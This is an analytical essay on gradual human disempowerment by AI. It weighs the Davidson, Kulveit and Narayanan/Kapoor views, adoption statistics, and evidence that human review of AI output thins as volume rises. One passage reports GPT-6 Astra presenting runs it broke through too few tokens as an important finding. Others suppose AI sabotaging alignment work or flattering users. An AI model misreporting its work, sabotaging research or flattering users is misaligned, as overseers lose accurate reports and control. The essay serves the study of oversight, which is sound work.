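The researcher Tom Davidson published rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment reduce to one of two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI or a small group of people ending up with the power. He can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. People outside the small group would still lose power if it became that concentrated.

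Davidson's economic argument is that if neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems with legal rights could earn wages of their own, but he expects competition between copies to keep those wages low. If an instance costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3, somebody will start more copies to collect the difference, and pay will fall until it barely covers the cost of running a copy. An AI system earning that little can't save. If some did grow rich, governments could tax more than half of their income and give it to people. A commenter objected that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs and turn the surplus into a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs.

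He finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. By his count, a few dozen people control the governments and companies that matter most. If their AI systems are aligned, they can ask an adviser that is truthful and more capable than any human where their present course leads. If it warned them that they were about to lose power, they would have a strong reason to stop. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

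Kulveit and colleagues treat delegation mostly as a loss. Davidson replies that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that *not* handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A city that lets an AI system time its traffic lights may get the shorter queues its residents have wanted for years, even though the residents decide less than before. The number of automated decisions is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. But the residents may also want to be able to overrule the system, and they could lose that ability if the city dismisses the engineers who know how to run the lights without it.

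Davidson also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait. A takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, and powerful opponents would resist any response. A gradual shift would let people study the problem as it developed, with capable AI to help them. But people can lose the ability to respond during the same years. The insurer could discover its model's tilt after five years and by then be unable to operate without the model.

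Davidson answers partly that the dangerous conditions wouldn't last. The most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment requires AI systems that are persistently somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Davidson imagines developers setting millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking over 100 times faster than a person. Either they would make progress, and better-aligned systems would do better alignment research, or they would sabotage the work, which would make this a case of power-seeking AI. But the work might also be too hard to divide up for extra researchers to help much, a possibility Trammell raised about automated research in general. Davidson allows for something like this when he says that an intermediate level of misalignment might persist.

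He then tries to argue against himself by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Customers like AI that flatters them and approves of what they are already doing. Frank warnings about the future make the companies look bad, so they stop offering AI that is truthful on those subjects, and eventually their own owners and staff have no access to it either. Rival countries can't verify each other's systems, because none will let another's AI inspect its code and training data.

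Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. He argues that customers will demand truthful AI wherever they can check its answers, and that this honesty may carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth. He would like to see concrete cases in which institutions have strong incentives to harm people, for instance by no longer producing food, and some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. Evidence that leaders regularly ignored honest warnings from AI would also count against his argument. One commenter pointed out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them.

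### Whom the systems obey

In his reply to the post, Kulveit expects gradual disempowerment to remain a danger even if AI systems are aligned in the sense that they do what their developers want and handle conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that the danger would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Developers can make a system obedient without coming close to that standard.

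A government's AI systems also have to be aligned to somebody. If they serve the state as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee the problem and adjust the systems' goals. Kulveit answered that leaders often serve their organisations more than they direct them. This is plausible for a minister who spends two years in a department of 50,000 people, but much less so for a founder who holds most of the votes in an AI company.

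Like Duvenaud, he uses kings who became figureheads as an example, specifically Britain's. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI's execution in France gave later British monarchs a good reason to yield. If so, the monarchy is better evidence for an open struggle than for a drift that nobody would notice. The commenter did allow that there was also a quieter cause, since most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them sincerely came to believe that aristocrats should have less power.

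AI systems could persuade people in a similar way if they wrote most of what people read. Davidson thinks human customers would keep culture in check, because people exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want, so they can't be an independent check on it. Both effects are familiar, since people give up habits that ruin their friends but also take up many harmful ones because their friends have them.

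Davidson and his critics disagreed less about money. So that households wouldn't depend on the state to approve payments each year, he suggested that governments use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. The state would still have to protect the accounts, and as one commenter noted, people without wages would have little to fall back on if it failed to do so.

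### What a loyal adviser can do

An *AI representative* is an AI system that faithfully advises and acts for one person. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such systems, as does the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The idea can work even if people act only out of self-interest. A shareholder who wants to keep her power could ask her representative whether a proposed reorganisation would reduce it, and vote against the reorganisation if so. If enough shareholders did this, the company would stay under human control without anyone having to organise a campaign.

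Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, accepts that AI representatives for individuals would help "at the margin" but doubts that they would be enough, because companies and governments would have AI systems too, and probably better ones. For illustration, he divides the world's ability to pursue goals into 60% for individuals, 20% for companies and 20% for states. Suppose AI makes individuals twice as effective but makes companies and states four times as effective. The individuals' 60 units become 120 and the 40 held by companies and states become 160, so the individuals' share falls from 60% to about 43%.

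Individuals already face an unequal contest with large companies, and Kulveit thinks that AI would make it worse. At present both sides rely on human thinking, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit a company. With AI, the company can buy a stronger model than the customer's and run it for longer on each problem. It can also have thousands of instances share information and pursue one strategy, whereas individuals' representatives serve clients who want different things. Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how such differences would affect the outcome. His research group tried having various kinds of AI systems bargain with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funds.

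Duvenaud, his co-author, isn't certain either. He confirmed in a comment that the paper's claim applies even to fully aligned representatives, and wrote that the crux for him is whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He asks whether small states in an arms race could stop it if each had an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed. But they might also race to make binding threats first, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually ruin them.

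In the insurance example, the model wrongly refused 400 claims a day, or 100,000 over 250 working days. Suppose each claim is worth $3,000. For a few dollars, a representative could read a claimant's policy and draft an appeal that she would never have written herself, and falling prices make such help affordable for people with very little money. But if one appeal could decide how courts treat all the others, she has $3,000 at stake and the insurer has $300 million, so the insurer can afford to spend far more on it than she can.

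The claimants could act together. Their representatives could compare refusals, find the tilt that the insurer's reviewers had missed, and ask each claimant to pledge $20 towards a joint case, payable only if at least half of the 100,000 agreed. If they did, the pledges would raise at least $1 million. Most of the difficulty used to be finding 100,000 strangers and gaining their trust, but representatives could do that in an afternoon.

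Loyal representatives wouldn't remove the temptation to let other people pay. If a victory would benefit every claimant, each claimant's representative, loyal only to her, might advise her to keep her $20. A court can solve this by deducting the costs from everyone's compensation, as American courts do in class actions. The freight companies also need outside help. Their advisers might easily draft an agreement that both boards will review large contracts, but each board would still gain by breaking it, and competition law might forbid rivals to make it. A regulator could require the reviews instead.

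Loyal advisers are therefore most useful when people don't understand what is happening or lack the means to organise. They can do much less for a client who has nothing that others need. Duvenaud compares such clients to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but those representatives can't earn as much as people who work for themselves, and they become a small, powerless group. Developers and tax collectors want the land, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell. The rent then bankrupts them. The monkeys become poor because of how the story sets up their economy, so the story illustrates the fear without showing that it is likely to come true.

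Kulveit has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Representatives can't replace courts, regulators and what he calls a state "aligned with empowering its citizens". But he argues mainly that individuals would lose ground to companies and states, which is compatible with Davidson's belief that a few people would still control those institutions. Experiments could help decide between them. Kulveit's case would be weaker if AI negotiators of unequal ability regularly reached agreements that protected the weaker side's client, without a judge to enforce them. Davidson's would be weaker if stronger negotiators took nearly everything, or if honest advisers left their clients stuck in races that all of them wanted to end.

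### Why adoption might stay slow

Much of this would matter less if institutions took decades to hand over their decisions to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and to remain largely under people's control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it like a separate species. They don't mean that its effects will be small, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

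One of their arguments is that capability differs from power. A system's capability is what it can do, while its power also depends on where people put it and what they let it control. Narayanan made this point in a podcast interview, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), and added that the environment is "something that we control". A model may be able to run a freight company, but it can't sign a contract until the company gives it permission. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, control would stay mainly with people and organisations, and working with AI and controlling it would be a growing part of people's jobs.

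This is a strong objection to the assumption that a more intelligent system automatically gains power. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who agree that people grant the permissions but ask whether competition will leave them much choice. At the freight company, people still controlled the system's environment when the board dropped its reviews. The "we" in Narayanan's remark also includes boards, governments and customers with conflicting interests. A person whose job is to control AI stays in charge only if she sometimes overrules it and can enforce her decisions.

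Their other argument is that the economic effects of a new AI capability lag behind the capability itself. In a talk, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention and a code editor that uses it is a product, which individuals then learn to use for simple apps. Deeper changes come later, as people adapt what they do to the technology. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan list some of the causes of delay: companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation.

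Suppose the insurer needs 12 months to build a claims system around a model, 24 months to reorganise its departments and 12 months to satisfy its regulator. A much better model might cut the building time to one month, but the whole process would still take 37 months, down from 48. Further improvement would save at most one more month, unless the model also helped with the reorganisation or the regulator. A new insurer would have no old departments to reorganise, but it would still need a licence and customers who trusted it.

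Kapoor disagreed with the scenario AI 2027 on two points, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of an interview with him. He thought that current AI systems were not technically on track to achieve general intelligence, and that even capable systems could not wield power in the real world without human and institutional choices.

AI progress has badly weakened the first point. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They had many criticisms, including that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't reported any check on whether the agents had copied existing code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. Employers in late 2026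 have far less reason than they did in early 2025 to keep a job for people on the grounds that AI can't do it.

The second point still holds, because a capable system still has to get its permissions from somebody. Most of the argument about delays holds too, and how quickly organisations delegate decisions has to be measured. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and say that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reforms. This falls well short of a promise that existing institutions will correct the problem by themselves.

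The theory of gradual disempowerment also predicts slow adoption. In the earlier model of competing firms, cutting the delegating firms' annual advantage from 20% to 5% delayed the point at which they held half the market by about 33 years. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe might have a similar effect. The extra years would help if people used them to write better laws or test whether they could still run things without AI, but if people just grew more dependent on AI, the delay would only postpone the same outcome.

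The delays also protect some institutions better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a criminal who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Similarly, a ruler who wants to automate a few security offices doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly clear about what would change their minds. They don't accept a single product as evidence for or against their view, and in their guide they called it strange that people had moved towards that view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he argues, no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The best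 evidence against him would therefore be large organisations in many industries handing over important decisions to AI within months of a new model's release. Evidence that the people supervising AI could no longer overrule it would be just as damaging, even if they had lost that ability slowly.

### Whether resistance would correct the shift

Public pressure might also force employers and officials to slow their adoption of AI. A wave of job losses, for example, might lead to strikes, new laws or the election of a government that restricts AI. In Jedlička's view, scenarios of gradual disempowerment lack this kind of feedback, in which a change provokes a response that slows it. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but they expect an AI-assisted security force to contain it, and Jedlička thinks they treat the public as onlookers.

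He lists several ways in which people's reactions could change the outcome. One is that a belief can have effects even if it is false. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it whether or not AI was the cause. The actual cause of job cuts like Block's would then matter less than what the public blamed for them.

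Jedlička's historical examples show that new machines have often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He sees hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison their training data, and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 campaign for rules on the use of AI as precursors of similar resistance. The workers now at risk include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

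Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines stayed. His examples are much stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will win. Resistance could even speed up the shift, because a government facing unrest has more reason to automate its police. Jedlička also acknowledges that a suppressed uprising may strengthen the existing order.

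People would also take different sides. He expects those whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, and people who grow fond of AI systems may do the same. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Other people may react against systems that seem to limit their freedom. "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" (his terms) could end up in a long political fight, and neither side would necessarily restore ordinary people's influence.

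Timing also matters because, as Jedlička describes, early decisions can become hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 set the track width for most new railways, and changing it became more expensive with every mile of track. AI progress has made early resistance more likely, because it now threatens the jobs of people with money, education and political connections. But a strike that could have kept the insurer's model out would achieve little once the model had replaced most of the staff.

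Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may use its labour protections and social insurance to soften the shock, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States has so far relied more on voluntary measures. This divergence makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. It would also let people compare countries. For example, voters told that nobody could run a modern hospital without automated management could look at a country that did.

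Competition between countries limits how much correcting the shift helps. Suppose two economies start out the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 2% a year, while the other delegates freely to AI and grows by 5%. After 30 years the cautious country is 81% richer than it was, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 30%. Its citizens may be content with that and still govern themselves, but they would have less say over trade rules, military security and anything else the two countries had to settle together. If the growth gap were only half a percentage point, they would hardly notice the difference.

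Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could transform politics before such AI exists. He calls this a *social singularity*, the point at which people react strongly enough to the AI they expect that they change the AI companies build. A prediction of gradual disempowerment could then turn out to be false because it alarmed people into preventing it. This is a real possibility but a poor reason to relax, since it depends on people taking the prediction seriously.

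Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns that judging the odds only from cases that turned out well is survivorship bias. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupted without warning. His view is therefore difficult to test by waiting, since a decade without unrest would be only weak evidence against it.

Comparing countries would be a better test. If he is right, people should end up making more of the important decisions in countries with strong unions, hostile voters or strict laws, and the difference should outlast a single government. If those countries delegated the same decisions to AI only a year or two later than everyone else, organised opposition would seem to be just another source of delay.

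## How much decision-making has been handed to AI, and how well people review it

Nobody yet tracks on a large scale whether people or AI systems make the important decisions, so countries cannot be compared on this. Polling firms and statistical offices count how many people use AI, and other researchers test whether AI can do a job as well as a person. Readers can easily mistake either figure for a measure of how much people have allowed AI systems to decide.

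How much people use AI, how capable it is and how much authority they give it can vary independently. A lawyer who has a chatbot correct the spelling in every letter uses AI all day but delegates almost nothing. A hospital may use AI only to choose which patients to see first, but it has delegated some of its most important decisions. An employer may forbid a very capable system to spend any money, while an enthusiast may put a poor one in charge of his savings.

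The dispute over gradual disempowerment depends largely on whether the people who supervise AI can still overrule it in practice. Figures on AI use can't settle that question, but they give a rough idea of how much decision-making people could have handed over.

### How many people and firms use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Firms now predict their own adoption fairly well. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on research at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Adoption looks more like the slow spread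 that Narayanan and Kapoor describe than a rush to keep up with rivals.

Longer trends are harder to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, even though its use of AI hadn't changed.

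Survey results also depend on who answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms. In the working-paper version, the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Surveys of individuals produce higher figures, partly because some people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one such survey, and Gallup (2026) regularly polls American employees.

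| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% |
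| Employees, August 2026 | AI at work every day | 16% |

Most of this use is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, and 66% used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Their working paper reports AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 14% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done at their organisation.

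But 45% of the firms using AI, or roughly 8% of all firms, used it for strategy and business development. A manager who always follows a model's advice about which market to enter next may truthfully describe this as help with a task, so a survey about tasks won't detect the delegation. Only about one business in ten responded to the survey, 117,000 in all, and those that did may use AI differently from the rest.

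A survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos comes closer to measuring delegation. In August 2026, one in five of the American workers surveyed said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Some of those coworkers will have lost a little leverage. However, whoever delegated the work could still reject the result, just as they could when a colleague did it.

### Whether AI can do a whole job

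Employers have more reason to give up that right of rejection if AI can complete a job without help. The Remote Labor Index tests whether it can, using freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The system's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

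When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5% of its 240 projects, or 6 projects. Claude Fable 5 later raised the best score to 15.8% (38 projects), partly because of better software for running the agents. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new high of 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, with less encouraging results for office automation. According to Stewart, the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

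*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch's researchers graded AI models' work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them, and it would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the trial. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

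Hong repeated the trial in November with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and again none met the standard for an employee. By then the trial no longer included making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on its first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step.

The scores from the two tests aren't comparable. The 41.3% is the share of whole projects that succeeded, whereas Epoch's score is based on the share of requirements met, so a model could score 65% without completing any task. The work also differs, since a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and a clear end product, while much of the difficulty in Epoch's tasks lay in judging what was worth doing.

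Both tests suggest why human review still matters, though neither measures how much authority AI has been given. If a client gave Fable 5.2 a hundred projects like those in the index, about 59 of the results would fall short of professional work, and someone would have to examine all hundred unless the client could guess which ones.

Human review may be harder to do well as AI models improve. If 99 of a model's 100 projects were good, a reviewer would spend nearly all her time approving sound work, and she might stop looking closely long before the bad one arrived. Her employer might also question whether to keep paying her. Human review could therefore be weakest when a system is very good but still makes serious mistakes.

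### How authority passes from a person to a system

Authority usually passes to AI without anyone recording it. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 is an exception because it has a written schedule for loosening oversight. In the pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the schedule.

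- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. The system recommends a treatment and the physician decides, provided that she considers each case instead of just signing.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each prescription after the system has issued it. The system now makes the decision. The physician can correct a mistake, but the patient may already be using the wrong cream.
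- After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample. No doctor looks at the other prescriptions unless something goes wrong.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If 3% of the system's prescriptions were wrong, the chance of 100 correct ones in a row would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. A first stage with no errors would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 3%. By the same calculation, 500 correct prescriptions in a row would be good evidence of a rate below about 0.6%.

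Now suppose that the service grew to 1,000 patients a week, that 0.6% of prescriptions were wrong, and that the physician sampled 50. There would be six wrong prescriptions a week, and the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. On average, it would take about four weeks for a single error to turn up in the sample, and the physician would still have to recognise it. (The weekly figures are invented for illustration.)

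This is a sensible way to treat acne. Hospitals extend trust to trainee doctors in much the same way, and the short list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can do. In the final stage, the physician keeps some authority over the programme as a whole, but not over individual patients. To use it, she needs a sample large enough to reveal a problem and the power to pause the service or require approval of every case again. A state that applied the same schedule to riskier drugs would need much larger samples. Utah already lets another company's AI system renew nearly 200 common medications, although a doctor originally chose the drug.

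Few workplaces have stages as clear as Utah's three, but their staff seem to be moving in a similar direction. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises an April 2026 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group that studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where those companies had introduced AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in how much skill the jobs required.

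The finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted this kind of change. But a supervisor can have more influence than before or almost none. A factory worker who used to run one machine and can now stop ten has gained influence. If the company judges her by output and she would have to justify every stoppage to her manager, she may never stop any of them. The researchers would have to know how often supervisors stopped a system, and what happened to those supervisors afterwards, to tell these cases apart.

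In an August 2026 paper described in the same article, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi worry about two ways supervision could fail. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may pay less and less attention. They may also lose the skills they need to supervise it, as may have happened to the doctors who searched for bowel growths with AI assistance. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that these dangers exist but don't measure how common they are.

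People can also give an AI system more authority than its abilities justify. Individuals need no one's permission to let an AI system act freely with their own money or projects. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that within a week of Fable 5.2's release, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked it to start a profitable business. A large company would have taken longer to agree to that, mainly because more people could have objected.

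### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies are the best place to study human review because their tools record who proposed each change to a program, who reviewed it and what comments they left. A developer submits changes in a batch called a *pull request*. Traditionally, at least one colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used company records of who used AI tools and when to compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. It then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the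 same.

The company met its goal after ten months. Active developers each submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They couldn't separate the rest of the increase from the effects of other changes across the company. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

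Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the extra reviewing mostly with AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one human colleague fell from 89% to 68%.

These percentages don't show how much the amount of code grew. The table shows roughly what happened to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the 310 that later replaced them, assuming that all of the study's percentages use the same early-2025 baseline.

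| What a human colleague did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed increased ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more of them without comment. Reviewers may already have been giving as much careful attention as they could.

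Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and the study can't show how often they did. It found that developers undid changes no more often than before and needed no more fixes afterwards. Perhaps the company had been reviewing too much, or the AI reviewers were catching most of the faults. If so, its staff had delegated a dull job to something that did it adequately, as Davidson would recommend.

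However, developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem. Suppose the AI-written code gradually tied the company to a particular supplier, or made the program too complicated for its own engineers to follow. Each change would work, so nobody would undo it, but the company would have lost some of its ability to choose differently. He and colleagues similarly note that the share of pull requests the company accepts stayed nearly level, but that this is weak evidence of quality because the people and programs reviewing them may have become more lenient.

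The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so its experience may show what other companies will see later, or it may be untypical. Its figures also count only review by a second person, so they leave out any checking by the developer who submitted the code, who may have read every line the AI system wrote.

Projects with public code show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined publicly available AI research software from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no visible trace of AI, and this share hardly changed after early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a visible trace of AI.

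That gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors equally, so a few very active people probably account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for contributors whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the human review rate fell below 30%. For similar contributors in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, it was only about 50%. Some people were evidently already producing more than their colleagues could read, and AI seems to have made this worse. AI use is also higher than the study could detect, since many developers leave no trace of it.

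### People who ask AI what to do

When people take advice from AI in private, nobody is assigned to review it. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how often such advice might lead people away from their own judgement. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. With two colleagues at Anthropic, they used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves.

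The models checked conversations for three dangers. A conversation might distort a person's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It might replace their moral judgements, as when they ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept the answer. Or the AI system might make a personal decision for them. In one group of conversations, people asked the AI system to write complete romantic messages and say when to send them, used the messages with little or no change, and immediately asked what to do next.

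The study classed each danger as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

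These figures measure potential harm, and there is less evidence of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on the system's advice, for example by regretting a message because it hadn't sounded like them. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

Users may not correct the problem themselves, since they gave favourable ratings to a higher share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than of conversations overall. Among the conversations users chose to rate, these potentially harmful ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Developers who train models on such ratings may reward the behaviour, much as Christiano feared that advisers would learn to please investors. But the people who submit ratings aren't typical of all users,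 and the mix of raters may have changed during the year.

The classifications are also rough. The study reports that more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a mild case as moderate and still be counted as agreeing. Such errors would matter a great deal for the 8% figure and somewhat less for the rare severe cases.

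The study doesn't count all deference as a loss. A driver who forgets how to read a map because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants. By the same standard, someone who follows an AI system's advice on which boiler to buy has lost nothing if the boiler suits her needs. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how much decision-making people have handed to AI in total. It also covers consumer accounts rather than the firms and governments whose decisions affect everyone else.

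### The measurement that is missing

People in most workplaces still have the formal authority to overrule AI, but how well that authority works is much less certain. At the company with the best records, careful human attention did not keep pace with the amount of work, although no one had decided to trust AI more. Kulveit and colleagues would expect to see this early on. A well-run company would also review a tool less closely once it had proved reliable, and the existing data cannot show which explanation is correct.

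Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that no globally comparable data yet exist on which tasks firms delegate to AI and how often people override it. Even a count of overrides would be hard to interpret. If managers overturn 1% of an AI system's decisions, the system may be right 99% of the time, or the managers may be approving its mistakes without checking them properly.

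It would be more useful to know what share of an AI system's wrong decisions people actually correct. That share depends on how many decisions they look at, how many of the wrong ones they recognise, and how often their objection changes the outcome:

share corrected = share examined × share recognised × share of objections that take effect

He and colleagues measured only the first of these, which was 68% at the end of their study. If reviewers recognised half of the serious faults they saw and could always have them fixed, they would stop 34% of all serious faults. If they recognised one in ten, they would stop about 7%, but the company's records would look the same in both cases.

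An organisation could estimate the missing numbers by planting mistakes. Airport security services already do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners react. A hospital could mix some unsuitable recommendations with an AI system's real ones and have someone ready to stop any that doctors approved. It should also include sound recommendations, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every mistake but also turn down good advice.

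The result would be most informative if organisations repeated the exercise every year. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if reviewers kept catching about as many planted mistakes while AI took over more of the work. If reviewers caught fewer each year, or if managers let decisions stand after reviewers found mistakes in them, people's formal authority would be losing its effect.

Planted mistakes have to be ones that somebody recognises as mistakes, so the exercise would probably miss a slight bias spread over thousands of defensible decisions, like the one in the insurer's claims. Finding such a bias requires comparing many decisions with what people would have decided independently. This is harder if every available AI system has the same bias, because a second system can't then help check the first.

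## Whether many separate AI systems would push in the same direction

How much combined influence thousands of limited AI systems could have also depends on whether they share the same biases. If one insurer's model is slightly too strict and another's is slightly too generous, claimants as a group lose little, but the effects add up if every insurer's model errs in the same direction.

### What a small shared bias does to the total

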